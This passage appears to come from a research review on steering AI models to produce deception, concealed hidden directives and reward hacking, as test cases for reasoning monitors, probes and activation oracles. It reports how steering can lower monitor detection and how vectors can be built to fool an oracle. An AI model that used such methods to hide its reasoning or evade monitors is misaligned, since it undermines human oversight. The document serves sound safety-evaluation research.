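| Technical | 22 (50.0%) | 17 of 22 (77.3%) |
| Concealment | 20 (45.5%) | 16 of 20 (80.0%) |
| Sycophancy | 16 (36.4%) | 14 of 16 (87.5%) |
| Pragmatism | 12 (27.3%) | 12 of 12 (100.0%) |

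The largest drop came with the rationalize vector, when the detector missed seven cases instead of two. If the vector had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur about 6% of the time (by Fisher's exact test), and this is the most striking of six comparisons. The vector aimed directly at concealment had a smaller effect.

Two follow-up tests make the effect look even weaker. Duzan and Stickland combined the rationalize vector with system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) that told the model to ignore off-topic context. In their main benchmark, prompts like these had made influence harder to detect. In this test, the monitor caught 57 of 60 cases across three such prompts, far more than with the vector alone. The prompts may have drawn the model's attention to the detail, so that its reasoning mentioned it, or much of the original drop in detection may have been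 chance.

They also tried the three most promising vectors on other tasks. On everyday choices between two options, such as flights, the monitor detected 34% of cases without steering and 35% to 42% with it, so the vectors did not help hide anything. On hard multiple-choice questions, the monitor detected only 5% of cases without steering, so the rate could hardly fall further.

This is weak evidence that steering can defeat a monitor on one kind of task. Duzan and Stickland note that they tested only one model, layer and steering strength, and that steering is a coarse intervention compared with misalignment in the weights. They think the results are little guide to whether a monitor would catch more carefully built model organisms.

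Shi and colleagues ran a larger test. They put a hidden directive in the system prompt, either a harmless one, such as to use metric units, or a harmful one, such as to promote an invented investment product. The full version of the prompt also banned phrases like "based on my instructions". To get a vector for hiding the directive, they averaged the difference in activations between prompts with and without the ban. They then steered with

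*h*′ = *h* + α‖*h*‖*v̂*

where *v̂* is the vector scaled to length 1. A strength of 0.5 therefore adds a vector half as long as the activation itself, which makes strengths comparable across layers and models.

One detector searched the reasoning for 25 patterns of wording that refer to the instructions or to the ban. The other was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given only the reasoning and rated how suspicious it was from 0 to 100. On MiniMax-M2.5, a large open reasoning model, steering toward hiding cut the share of answers that the pattern search caught from 43.8% to 21.9%. Gemini's flag rate changed by only 0.6 percentage points, and the steered model kept following the directive about as often as before.

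A second experiment, on Qwen3-14B, gave a similar result, with a smaller effect on the keyword search. The hiding vector lowered the share of answers the search caught from 7.5% to 6.5%, while a random vector of the same length raised it to 12.5%. The language model flagged 93% to 98% of the answers at every steering strength.

Flag rates that high call for caution, because a monitor that flags nearly everything will do so whatever the steering vector does. On unsteered reasoning, the monitor distinguished harmful directives from no directive, with AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.97 across eight models. For harmless directives, however, it performed at or below chance on four of the eight, and the steering runs included both kinds of directive. An AUROC comparing steered reasoning with and without a directive would be more informative than a flag rate.

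The two studies probably disagree partly because their prompts leave different amounts of evidence in the model's reasoning. A model told to recommend a risky portfolio has to argue for it, so its reasoning can reveal the directive without mentioning instructions. When the keyword search found nothing in unsteered reasoning about a harmful directive, the monitor could still identify the directive's specific target in 82% of cases. A model that drops a library because of a remark about the library's maintainers can give true technical reasons for the choice, and once it stops mentioning the remark, its reasoning contains no evidence of the remark's influence.

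*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) follows up reports that steering can also make models more likely to acknowledge what influenced an answer. But a vector may make the model rely on the influence more often, which would increase the number of acknowledgments without making the reasoning more faithful.

### Trained models on the same coding tasks

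In another appendix, Duzan and Stickland report running their coding test on models that other researchers had trained to cheat. Those researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. In this case, the training rewarded hacks. With checkpoints saved during training, Duzan and Stickland could see whether the models' reasoning became less informative as training went on.

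| Model | Training steps | Monitor detected the influence | Changed library |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 0 | 75% | 41% |
| OLMo 7B | 20 | 75% | 28% |
| OLMo 7B | 100 | 42% | 28% |
| OLMo 7B | 480 | 50% | 33% |
| OLMo 7B | 1,000 | 33% | 19% |
| OLMo 7B | 1,200 | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0 | 88% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 200 | 93% | 64% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 350 | 94% | 68% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 400 | 92% | 59% |

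During this training, detection fell by two-thirds for OLMo, a small open model, and stayed high for GPT-OSS, a much larger one from OpenAI. Duzan and Stickland call the OLMo trend only suggestive because each checkpoint has few cases. The detection rate also covers only runs in which the model changed its library. OLMo did that about half as often by the end, so the later figures come from fewer cases and may come from a different mix of them.

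The monitor checked for the influence of a stray remark rather than for cheating. Reward hacking has no obvious connection with that influence, so the experiment tests whether training a model on one fault makes its reasoning reveal less about another.

These figures also don't show whether steered or trained models are harder for a monitor to catch. The steered model was Qwen3-8B and the trained ones were OLMo and GPT-OSS, so any difference between the two appendices could come from the underlying models rather than the method. A proper comparison would steer one copy of a model, train another, and score both with the same monitor.

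### One vector as detector and cause

*When Thinking LLMs Lie* (Wang, Zhang and Sun, 2025) is an early example of using one method both to detect deception and to induce it. The researchers used QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. To produce lies, they told the model that it would be deleted if it revealed the truth, then asked it yes-or-no questions about facts. For 400 statements, they took the activations at the prompt's last token and subtracted the activations that a neutral prompt produced. The vector *v* was the direction along which these differences varied most.

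To classify a new case, they compared its activations *a* with the vector:

*p* = (cos(*a*, *v*) + 1) / 2

A value near 1 means that the activations point in nearly the same direction as the vector. This measure identified deception with 89% accuracy. Adding the vector at layers 39 to 55 with a strength of 15, under a prompt that said only that the model could choose to lie or be honest, raised the rate of lying from 0 to 40%. A further 8% of responses broke the rules of the task in some other way.

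Wang and colleagues measured the 89% figure on prompted cases without steering, so it doesn't show how often the detector catches steered lies. The test cases came from the threatening prompt and the one that offered a choice. In the steering experiment's baseline, the model never lied under the second prompt, so a classifier that only recognized the threat might have done well. The steering experiment does support the claim that a vector associated with deceptive prompts can also cause some deception.

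A monitor that reads the steered model's reasoning would find some lies easier to detect than others. In one example, the model wrote that Nestlé has its headquarters in Switzerland, questioned whether the user wanted a lie, and concluded that it had to give one, which any competent monitor should catch. In other cases, the model reached the honest answer in its reasoning but lied anyway, which would be much harder to detect from the reasoning alone.

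Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with the same structure in *The Geometry of Lies*. They had Llama 3.3 70B play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between the average activations for the two. As a detector, this direction had an average AUROC of 0.90 on five sets of lies. As a steering vector, it reduced the rate at which the model disclosed an unfavorable fact in role-play from 48% to 20% over 27 scenarios. Two random directions had no such effect.

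The experimenters didn't run the detector on the steered answers, so this result also isn't direct evidence about detecting steered lies. But it suggests a problem with using such answers as test cases. The steered model took on the manner of the deceptive characters, and Al Zami and colleagues think the vector may work through that speaking style. A detector could therefore catch the style in tests and still miss a liar who talks normally. The steering experiment was also small. It used one answer per scenario, and a single AI assistant judged the answers without knowing which were steered.

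The best direction for detecting a behavior may not be the best for causing it. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared two ways of computing directions in Llama 3.1 8B. For deception, logistic regression, a standard method for fitting a classifier, gave better detectors, while the difference between averages gave better steering vectors. For sycophancy the reverse was true, apparently partly because of the data. Al Zami and colleagues similarly found that steering with a probe that detected several kinds of lie fairly well barely changed disclosure. A researcher can therefore build test cases with one direction and a detector with another.

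### Probes on steered activations

*SteeringFrames* (2026) contains one of the few tests that run probes on a model while it is being steered. The researchers trained image frames, given as input, to shift the activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which takes both images and text, along chosen directions. This isn't steering in this report's strict sense, since nobody adds a vector by hand, but the intended effect on the activations is much the same.

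The probe projected the activations at the prompt's last token onto a direction and raised an alarm when the result fell outside its normal range. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, a probe on the direction used to train the frame raised an alarm on 91% to 100% of 96 prompts. Frames of random noise triggered the probes on at most 7% of prompts, so the alarms weren't just a response to an odd picture. This supports the claim that a detector can work on steered cases. However, a defender would rarely know the exact direction in advance, and testing with that direction is partly circular.

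Another probe used the direction associated with refusal, which normally separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99). Steering the model with a frame trained to make it comply reduced the AUROC to 0.55, close to chance, because the frame made harmful requests look harmless along that direction.

The angle between a steering vector and a linear probe's weights gives some idea of whether the probe will still work. Adding a vector *v* with strength α changes the score of a probe with weights *w* at that layer by α(*w* · *v*), which is zero if *v* is at right angles to *w*. Shi and colleagues found that the ban on mentioning instructions caused a shift at 85° to 94° to the direction that separated harmful from harmless directives. In three models, a probe fitted without the ban still classified every held-out case correctly when the ban was present. That test used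 prompts rather than steering, but a steering vector built from the same shift should leave the probe's score at that layer nearly unchanged.

### Vectors made to fool a detector

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in words about another model's activations. As *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes, researchers insert the activations into the oracle's own residual stream at placeholder tokens and then ask, for instance, what the model is thinking about. The insertion has the form

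*r*′ = *r* + *s*‖*r*‖ *h*/‖*h*‖

where *r* is the oracle's activation, *h* is the one under examination, and *s* is usually 1. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the oracle therefore receives only the direction of *h*, rescaled to a length it is used to.

*Dreaming Vectors*, a write-up of a project that took about 20 hours, describes an attempt to find vectors that an oracle will misread. The experimenter used Google's Gemma 2 9B and an oracle built from the same model. Each vector started as noise, and the experimenter adjusted it by gradient descent until the oracle gave a chosen answer with more than 99% probability. Steering the original model with these vectors sometimes produced the matching behavior. For example, when steered with a vector that the oracle described as being about birds, the model named five species of bird in response to a request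 for five animals.

The experimenter then looked for a vector that would convince the oracle without affecting the model. In simplified form, the search minimized

max(0, −log P(chosen answer | *v*) − 0.01) + average squared change in the final layer

The first term falls to zero once the oracle's confidence is high enough. The second penalizes changes the vector makes to the final layer's activations on neutral prompts. For birds, this worked in all three attempts. The oracle was just as confident as before, but the average squared change fell from 52 to 1.5, and the steered model named a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. At more than three times the usual strength, the model's answer became repetitive but still included no birds.

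The search worked reliably only for this concept. Even the ordinary vectors had a visible effect in only about 40% of examples, by the experimenter's rough estimate, and one aimed at sycophancy worked about 30% of the time. Nobody scored the outputs systematically.

The result supports only the narrow claim that someone with access to an oracle can construct a false alarm. The oracle also received the vector alone, whereas a steered model's activations would contain that vector mixed with everything else the model was computing. The opposite failure, in which a vector causes misbehavior but the oracle reports nothing unusual, matters more for safety. The write-up lists the search for such a vector as future work.

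Researchers can also steer the detector instead of the model it watches. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports doing this to Qwen3Guard, a model that flags harmful requests. The researchers computed a direction from indirect wording to blunt wording and added it to the guard's activations. The guard's flag rate on the same requests rose from 26% to 91%, while a random direction hardly changed it. A similar direction computed from harmless conversations raised the rate to 70% at the same strength. The guard seems to rely heavily on bluntness. If other monitors do too, steered test cases that are blunter than natural misbehavior would make those monitors look better than they are.

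### Training detectors on steered text

Developers can also use steered text as training data. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) studied hallucination, sycophancy, toxicity, and unfaithfulness (making claims that a supplied document doesn't support). For each fault, they computed vectors from 128 pairs of good and bad examples and used them to steer OLMo-2-7B to produce new bad responses. They then fine-tuned Mistral 7B to detect whether a response had the fault.

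Deshpande and colleagues replaced all the bad examples in the training data with steered responses and kept the good examples. For comparison, they trained one detector on the original bad examples and another on responses from a model they had prompted to misbehave. They tested every detector on the datasets' own test examples, none of which came from steering. The results therefore bear directly on whether detectors trained on steered responses work on unsteered ones, though the test examples came from the same datasets as the examples used to make the steering vectors.

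AUROC on unsteered test examples, by source of the bad training examples:

| Fault | Original | Prompted | Best steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 |
| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 |

The best steered data beat prompted data on three of the four faults, but the margin for hallucination is too small to mean much. The last column also makes steering look better than it is, because it shows the best of 28 runs, chosen by test-set score. Choosing the run by its score on separate validation data would give 0.771 for sycophancy and 0.687 for unfaithfulness, both still well above prompting, and 0.988 for hallucination, slightly below it. Only 29 of the 112 runs in the main experiment beat prompting, and none of those were for toxicity.

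Detector performance depended heavily on steering strength. With one type of hallucination vector, raising the strength from 0.4 to 0.7 cut the detector's AUROC from 0.988 to 0.653. For sycophancy and unfaithfulness, the runs that showed the fault most strongly tended to be worse training data and produce weaker detectors.

Loss of variety may be part of the reason. Deshpande and colleagues measured variety within each response by its vocabulary, and variety across a set of responses partly by how much the text could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses well. As steering strength increased, variety across the set fell in seven of eight combinations of model and fault. A detector trained on many versions of the same bad answer may learn to detect only that answer. Response length also changed with steering strength, so a detector could learn to judge by length.

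They recommend choosing settings by the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

*H* = 3 / (1/*S* + 1/*C* + 1/*D*)

A low value on any one of the three sharply lowers *H*. *H* correlated positively with the detector's AUROC for every fault, but only modestly, at 0.49 or less. In a smaller experiment that steered at only one layer, the correlation was between 0.62 and 0.65. The same advice seems sensible for test sets, since a hundred near-identical lies would provide much less information than a hundred varied ones.

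Steered data did help to build detectors in this experiment, but it is less clear when a developer would need it. For all four faults, detectors trained on the original bad examples were better than those trained on steered responses. When Deshpande and colleagues added steered responses to the original examples, the detectors scored about the same as with the originals alone. Steering seems most useful to a developer who has a hundred or so real examples and needs more. But making the vectors required 128 real bad examples, and the experiment had no detector trained on just those, so it can't show whether steering produces a better detector from them than ordinary training would.

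## Does a detector that reads activations catch the misbehavior or the injected vector?

A steering vector can set off a probe directly, whether or not the model misbehaves. At the steered layer, it changes a linear probe's score from *s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, where *b* is a constant, to

*s*′ = *w* · (*h* + α*v*) + *b* = *s* + α(*w* · *v*)

The added term doesn't depend on the prompt or on what the model does next. If it is large enough, the probe flags every steered run, including those in which the model behaves well. Such a test is circular because the experimenter has added the signal that the probe detects.

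Suppose the scores of good cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that a threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1%. Let *w* have length 1 and the added vector α*v* length 8. The shift is then 8 times the cosine similarity between the two. If nothing else about the activations changes, the results are:

| Cosine of *w* and *v* | Shift in score | Steered runs flagged | AUROC, steered against unsteered |
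|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 95% | 0.998 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 37% | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 2.7% | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 0.50 |
| −0.25 | −2 | under 0.001% | 0.08 |

When the cosine between the injected vector and the probe's direction is 0.5, the probe looks almost perfect, even though there is no misbehavior to detect. At 0.05, the effect is small. When the cosine is negative, steered runs score lower than ordinary ones, so the test makes the probe look worse than it is.

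A small cosine isn't always safe, because the effect of a shift depends on its size relative to the ordinary spread of scores. If the good cases had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, a shift of 0.4 would again flag about 95% of runs. Activations vary very little in most directions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports data with 8,192 numbers per activation but fewer than 100 effective dimensions. In that data, the plain cosine between two probes predicted how well a probe built on one kind of data worked on another with an *R*² of 0.56. Weighting each direction by how much the activations varied along it raised the *R*² to 0.98. Reporting the shift in standard deviations therefore seems better than reporting the angle.

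### Why the probe and the vector line up

The overlap is largest when the probe and the steering vector come from the same contrasting examples. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), the probe for recognizing tests is the difference between two average activations, which is also the usual way to compute a steering vector. If both are computed this way from the same data, the cosine between *w* and *v* is exactly 1.

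Other ways of fitting a probe give similar directions. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* that logistic regression gave directions close to the mean-difference vector at every layer, for both dishonesty and dismissiveness. In *Steering Awareness*, the cosine similarity with the mean-difference vector was 0.86 for logistic regression and 0.70 for ridge regression, though those vectors represented concepts rather than misbehavior.

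There is also a reason to expect this in theory. Suppose good and bad activations have normal distributions with different averages and the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the activations vary along each direction. If *v* is the difference between the averages, the best linear probe has weights *w* = Σ⁻¹*v*. Adding α*v* then shifts the score by

α√(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*)

standard deviations, a quantity that *Steering Awareness* derives as the signal-to-noise ratio for detecting steering. At α = 1 it equals the gap between the good and bad examples used to build the probe. The better the probe separates those examples, the more strongly the vector sets it off.

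Under these assumptions, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 separates the average good and bad cases by 2.33 standard deviations. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it catches only half of the real bad cases. Steering good cases at a strength of 2 moves them by 4.65 standard deviations, and the probe then flags 99% of them. Testing on steered cases would therefore make a mediocre probe look nearly perfect.

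Testing only behaviors that steer well can add to the problem, because it tends to exclude the cases that are hard for a probe. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering works best on behaviors whose good and bad activations separate cleanly along the line between their averages. Linear probes should do well on those behaviors too.

Bajwa and Poesio give the clearest evidence that a vector can move activations a long way without changing behavior much. They scaled each vector so that a strength of 1 moved the average good activation onto the average bad one. On one set of deception scenarios, a language model rated the unsteered answers 2.1 on a deception scale of 1 to 10, and no strength from −2 to 2 changed this rating by more than 1.4 points. On another set, the unsteered answers were rated 6.7, and the largest change was 1.3 points.

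They didn't run their probes on the steered activations, but a mean-difference probe at one of the steered layers would probably have scored these answers as high as deceptive ones. The vectors did have other effects, such as changing how readily the model answered "yes" on the second set when asked whether a transcript was deceptive. Each score also averages only 24 answers, and some behaviors responded much more to steering. On data like that used to build the vector, a strength of 2 raised the score for treating a situation as high-stakes from 4.1 to 7.5.

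### What a probe can read at each layer

The layer a detector reads matters as much as the angle. A language model computes each layer from the layers below it, at the current token and earlier ones. If we add the vector only at layer 15, the activations in layers 1 to 14 depend only on the text so far, and steering can affect them only by changing which tokens the model writes. A probe at layer 10 would give the same score if the unsteered model read the same text.

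At layer 15, the score is this text-only score plus the constant α(*w* · *v*). The model's internal response to the vector begins only at layer 16, so a probe at layer 15 can't detect it. Subtracting the constant would remove the circularity, but the probe would then measure only the effect of the changed text.

From layer 16 upward, the activations combine the text, the vector as later layers have transformed it, and whatever else the model computes because of the vector. Only the last could include something like a decision to deceive, so these layers are the most interesting ones for a deception probe. They are also the hardest to interpret, because simply subtracting the vector no longer works once other layers have processed it.

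When a model is steered at several layers, only the layers below the lowest steered layer are free of the vector. Putting the probe there may reduce its accuracy. Bajwa and Poesio steered sycophancy and high-stakes awareness best at layers 6 to 10 out of 32, but detected them best at layers 19 and 20.

### Four controls

**Random vectors of equal length** show whether any large disturbance would trigger the probe. They are a weak check on circularity because a random vector almost never lines up with *w*. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is about 0.016. In the example above, that shifts the score by 0.13, and the probe flags about 1.4% of runs. A linear probe will pass this control even if the real steering vector triggers it every time. The frames of random noise in *SteeringFrames* have the same limitation.

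**Vectors orthogonal to the probe.** A researcher can remove the part of the steering vector that overlaps with the probe:

*v*⊥ = *v* − (*w* · *v* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

Removing the part of a steering vector that lies along a probe's direction leaves a vector with no direct effect on the probe's score at the steered layer. If the original vector had a cosine of 0.5 with the probe's direction, the new one keeps 87% of its length, but at 0.95 it keeps only 31% and may no longer cause the misbehavior. Later layers can also turn the vector back toward a probe that reads there, so being orthogonal at the steered layer doesn't guarantee that a later probe will miss it. *Steering Awareness* trained a Gemma 2 9B model to report injected vectors. In that model, the disturbance started at layer 28 with a cosine of about 0.2 to a shared "detection" direction and reached about 0.75 by layer 41.

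**Steered runs in which the behavior did not appear** can serve as a control. If every run has the same vector at the same strength, the constant that the vector adds can't separate the bad runs from the good ones. In the example with a cosine of 0.5, the probe would flag 95% of both groups, and the AUROC between them would be 0.5. This control takes little extra work, since many steered runs turn out harmless. It works best with several answers to each prompt, because otherwise the probe might only be separating prompts that invite misbehavior from prompts that don't. An alarm on a harmless answer isn't necessarily false, because the vector may have inclined the model to lie without a lie appearing in the text.

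The researcher can feed the finished steered text to the original model, without the injected vector, and run the detector on the resulting activations. Any remaining alarm must come from the text. Herbster and colleagues also ran steered text through the unsteered model, but they did so to measure how probable each token was, as a check on whether the text looked natural.

This control removes both the vector and any real internal difference between telling a lie and reading one, so if the alarm disappears, either could be the explanation. Such differences can matter a good deal. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's tests, the honest and deceptive cases contained identical answers and differed only in the situation that the system prompt described. Four of their five probes reached an AUROC above 0.95. When the situation was the same and the answers differed, the best probe reached only 0.706. Those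 probes seem to depend more on context than on the words of the answer.

The last two controls are strongest together. If both are applied, a probe at a later layer might separate bad steered runs from good ones under the same vector better than it separates the same texts in the unsteered model. Neither a constant shift nor the wording could explain that difference, so the probe would have to be using something about how the steered model produced the text.

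### Models that report the vector

Language models can themselves learn to detect an injected vector. *Steering Awareness* fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a vector and which concept it stood for. The models trained on vectors for 500 concepts, added at the last token of the prompt about two-thirds of the way through the layers, and were tested on 121 new concepts. Fine-tuning raised Qwen 2.5 32B's detection rate from 7.9% to 95.5%, with no false positives on clean inputs, and the model named the concept in 71.2% of injections. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%.

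Detection depended on the vector's direction, much as it does for a linear probe. With all vectors scaled to the same length, Gemma 2 9B detected 91% of those from logistic regression, 64% of those from ridge regression, and 1% of those from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation. Across ten methods, the detection rate correlated strongly with the cosine similarity between each method's vectors and the mean-difference vectors used in training (*r* > 0.9). These models had apparently learned to detect one family of vectors rather than interference in general.

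A model that can tell when it is being steered might change its behavior during a test. This seems a limited worry for now, because models rarely reported an injection unless they had been trained to detect it, and the trained models were no better at resisting it. Steering the trained models toward a wrong answer to a factual question succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often than steering the original models.

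Moving the probe up a few layers won't remove the circularity, because the injected vector stays fairly recognizable even in a model without special training. In Gemma 2 9B, a single linear formula predicted what an injected vector would look like 13 layers later. The prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the actual result in the fine-tuned model and 0.79 in the original.

Probes can also learn to detect steering in general. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) describes linear probes that could distinguish steered from unsteered activations in Llama 3.1 8B, even after the researchers rescaled the steered ones to their original length. Accuracy rose with steering strength. A probe trained on steered examples of misbehavior and unsteered examples of good behavior may well learn to detect steering instead of misbehavior.

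### Can a prompt produce the same activations?

Even a probe that passes every control might only work on activations that never occur in ordinary use. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely, meaning with probability 1, no prompt gives the unsteered model exactly the same activations as steering does. (A function is surjective if it can produce every possible output, and the function here turns prompts into activations.) They have three theorems:

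- If the model's initial weights and the steering vector are both random, the chance that a steered activation equals an ordinary one is zero, for any two prompts and any positions in them.
- The same is true of a mean-difference vector computed from the model's own activations, under mild conditions on the contrasting prompts.
- If someone picks a vector that forces a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next token.

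The proofs treat the squared distance between a steered activation and an ordinary one as a function of the model's weights Θ:

*g*(Θ) = ‖*h*_ordinary(Θ) − (*h*_original(Θ) + *v*(Θ))‖²

This function is analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series around every point. Unless such a function is zero everywhere, its zeros have no volume, just as sin *x* is zero only at isolated points. So Mishra and colleagues only need to construct one set of weights for which *g* isn't zero, and they do this for each kind of case. They rely on earlier work to extend the result from random initial weights to trained ones.

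They also searched for prompts that would reproduce steered activations in three small models, the largest with about a billion weights. They used two steering vectors, one that removed refusal and one that gave the model an evil persona, with ten test prompts for each. Their search method tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that reproduces the given activation, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompt from ordinary activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt.

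This method assumes that the matching prompt has the same length as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also tried longer prompts. They put up to 64 examples of harmful requests and compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or more examples, Llama 3.2 1B began to comply, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In the other two models, the distance grew only slightly. The examples and the steering vector led to similar behavior through different activations.

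### What an exact mismatch means

The theorems don't show that steered activations are strange. A model with a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens and room for *K* of them accepts

|*V*| + |*V*|² + … + |*V*|ᴷ

prompts. That number is enormous but finite, so the activations that prompts can produce are isolated points in a continuous space. Almost any shift will miss all of them, including a shift a billion times smaller than the steering vector. Adding a billionth to a whole number gives something that isn't a whole number, but it is still very close to one. The result holds just as well for a vector too weak to change a single word as for one that makes the model malicious, so it can't measure either distance or effect.

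Exact equality is so strict that even an unsteered model can fail to match its own activations, because processing inputs in batches introduces small numerical differences. Mishra and colleagues therefore had to accept near matches in most of their searches. They leave to later work the question of how close steered activations come to ordinary ones.

One of their experiments seems to bear on closeness. When they replaced each steered activation with that of the nearest token, they usually got the original prompt back, even at high strengths. But this has more to do with direction than with distance. Let *h* be the original activation and *h*₂ that of another token. The steered activation *h* + α*v* is nearer to *h* whenever

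‖*h* − *h*₂‖² + 2α *v* · (*h* − *h*₂) > 0

If *v* is at right angles to the difference between the tokens, this holds however far *v* moves the activation. The experiment is useful for showing that the vectors didn't make one token look like another, but it doesn't show how far they moved the activations.

A fine-tuned model would probably fail the same test. Its weights differ from the original's, so its activations on any given prompt will almost certainly differ from everything the original model can produce. They are reachable only in the sense that prompts produce them in the fine-tuned model. The same is true of a steered model if one counts the vector as part of it. As Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out, adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a bias, one of the constants that a layer adds to its output:

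*h*_next = *W* *h* + (*b* + α*v*)

Exact reachability therefore gives no reason to prefer fine-tuned test cases, which also carry readable traces of their training.

For safety, it matters more whether some text could bring out the same behavior. Mishra and colleagues forced models to begin their answers with the word "Here" and counted how many of 572 harmful requests they answered without a standard refusal phrase. For Llama 3 8B, the share rose from 3.8% to 92.8%, compared with 99.0% for steering. On a version of that model trained to withstand disturbances to its activations, "Here" succeeded on 0% of requests, while steering still succeeded on 91%. Steering can therefore produce misbehavior that a particular text attack can't, though a different text might have worked. A detector's success on steered misbehavior may have little relevance to the misbehavior users will encounter.

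### Measuring the distance

A better measure would account for how much ordinary activations vary. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a step along each direction in units of the standard deviation in that direction. A step of 4 counts as 1 where the standard deviation is 4, and as 8 where it is 0.5. The method first reduces the activations to fewer dimensions, then counts an activation as ordinary if its distance is below the 95th percentile for real examples. This test seems much fairer than exact equality, since it also counts 5% of the real examples as unusual.

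The expression √(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*) from earlier is the Mahalanobis length of the steering vector, so it determines both how far steering moves the activations from their usual range and how easily the best linear detector can pick up the vector. Keeping it small makes the test cases more natural and less circular, but the steering may be too weak to produce any misbehavior.

The path that steering takes through the model's activations may matter, as well as how far it moves them. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares two ways of steering a model on questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. The outputs were far from the model's natural ones when steering followed a straight line, and much closer when it followed a curved surface fitted to the model's ordinary activations. The same may not hold for deception, which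 has no obvious structure like the days of the week.

### A constant push compared with a prompt

An instruction in the prompt also changes a model's activations, so it is a natural baseline for comparison with a steering vector. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) took answers that a model had written when instructed to show a trait. They ran the same answers through the model with and without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction had a strong effect on some tokens and almost none on others, whereas a fixed steering vector is applied with equal strength to every token.

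They measured the mismatch at each layer as

‖Δ_prompt − Δ_steering‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖

where each Δ is a change in activations. Doing nothing gives a value of 1. At the layer where the vector went in, single-layer steering scored above 1, so the steered activations were further from the instructed ones than unsteered activations were. To see how this can happen, suppose the instruction moves one token by 10 and another by 0.5, and steering moves both by 3 in the same direction. The errors are 0.7 and 5, for an average of 2.85. In later layers the mismatch fell below 1, apparently because the model redistributed the effect. This is a reason to test probes some way above the steered layer, even though the vector remains recognizable there.

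Heyman and Vandeputte also trained steering methods to imitate the effect of instructions. One method intervened at every layer and used a different strength for each token. From layer 10 onward, its activations differed less from those produced by an instruction than the activations produced by two equivalent instructions differed from each other. The model's answers were scored for how strongly they showed evil, sycophantic or hallucinating traits. At the same level of coherence as instructed answers, this method scored 92.5, compared with 91.5 for the instruction and 28.9 for an ordinary mean-difference vector. Constant vectors trained in the same way and added at every layer scored 95.8, so varying the strength by token can't fully explain the high score.

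These methods could make steered test cases more realistic, but only in the sense that they would more closely resemble instructed ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model that deceives on instruction may be playing a role. If so, a vector that closely reproduces the model's activations will probably reproduce the role-playing too.

### Declining validity at high strength

Xu and colleagues offer an account of why strong steering ruins a model's output. They assume that ordinary activations lie on or near a surface within the much larger space of possible ones, and that the later layers can process an activation properly only if it is near that surface. They call this property validity and, for positive strengths, model it as

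*D*(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / *L*)^(−*p*)

where α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is back on the surface, and *L* and *p* control how quickly validity declines. For a pair of answers that do and don't show a trait, they define preference as the log of the ratio of their probabilities. Utility is the log-odds of the model producing either answer, and it stands for general competence. The predictions are

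preference = (*k*α + *c*) *D*(α) + *b*₁

utility = *c*₂ *D*(α) + *b*₂

where *k* depends on how well the vector lines up with the trait, and the other letters are constants. Take α₀ = 0, *L* = 4, *p* = 1 and *k* = 1, with the constants in the first equation at zero:

| Strength | Validity | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

As steering strength increases, preference rises and then falls, like the rate of misaligned answers that Cao and colleagues measured, while validity falls throughout. In this example, validity has already fallen by half at the strength that produces the most misbehavior.

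Xu and colleagues fitted these curves to results from two models of 7 and 9 billion weights, on tests of psychopathy, power-seeking and ten other concepts. The curves fit closely, with *R*² above 0.95 in most settings. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the curves have several adjustable parameters and would fit many smooth rises and falls. Xu and colleagues also inferred validity from the models' answers instead of measuring distance from the surface, so the fits can't confirm that leaving the surface causes the decline.

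They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned the models and then multiplied the change in weights by larger and larger factors, so the decline isn't specific to steering. But people normally use a fine-tuned model at the scale at which it was trained, where training has kept its answers reasonably coherent. A mean-difference vector isn't trained to keep answers coherent at any strength, so a tester who turns up the strength until misbehavior is common may already be well into the decline.

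## How well do fine-tuned models serve as test beds?

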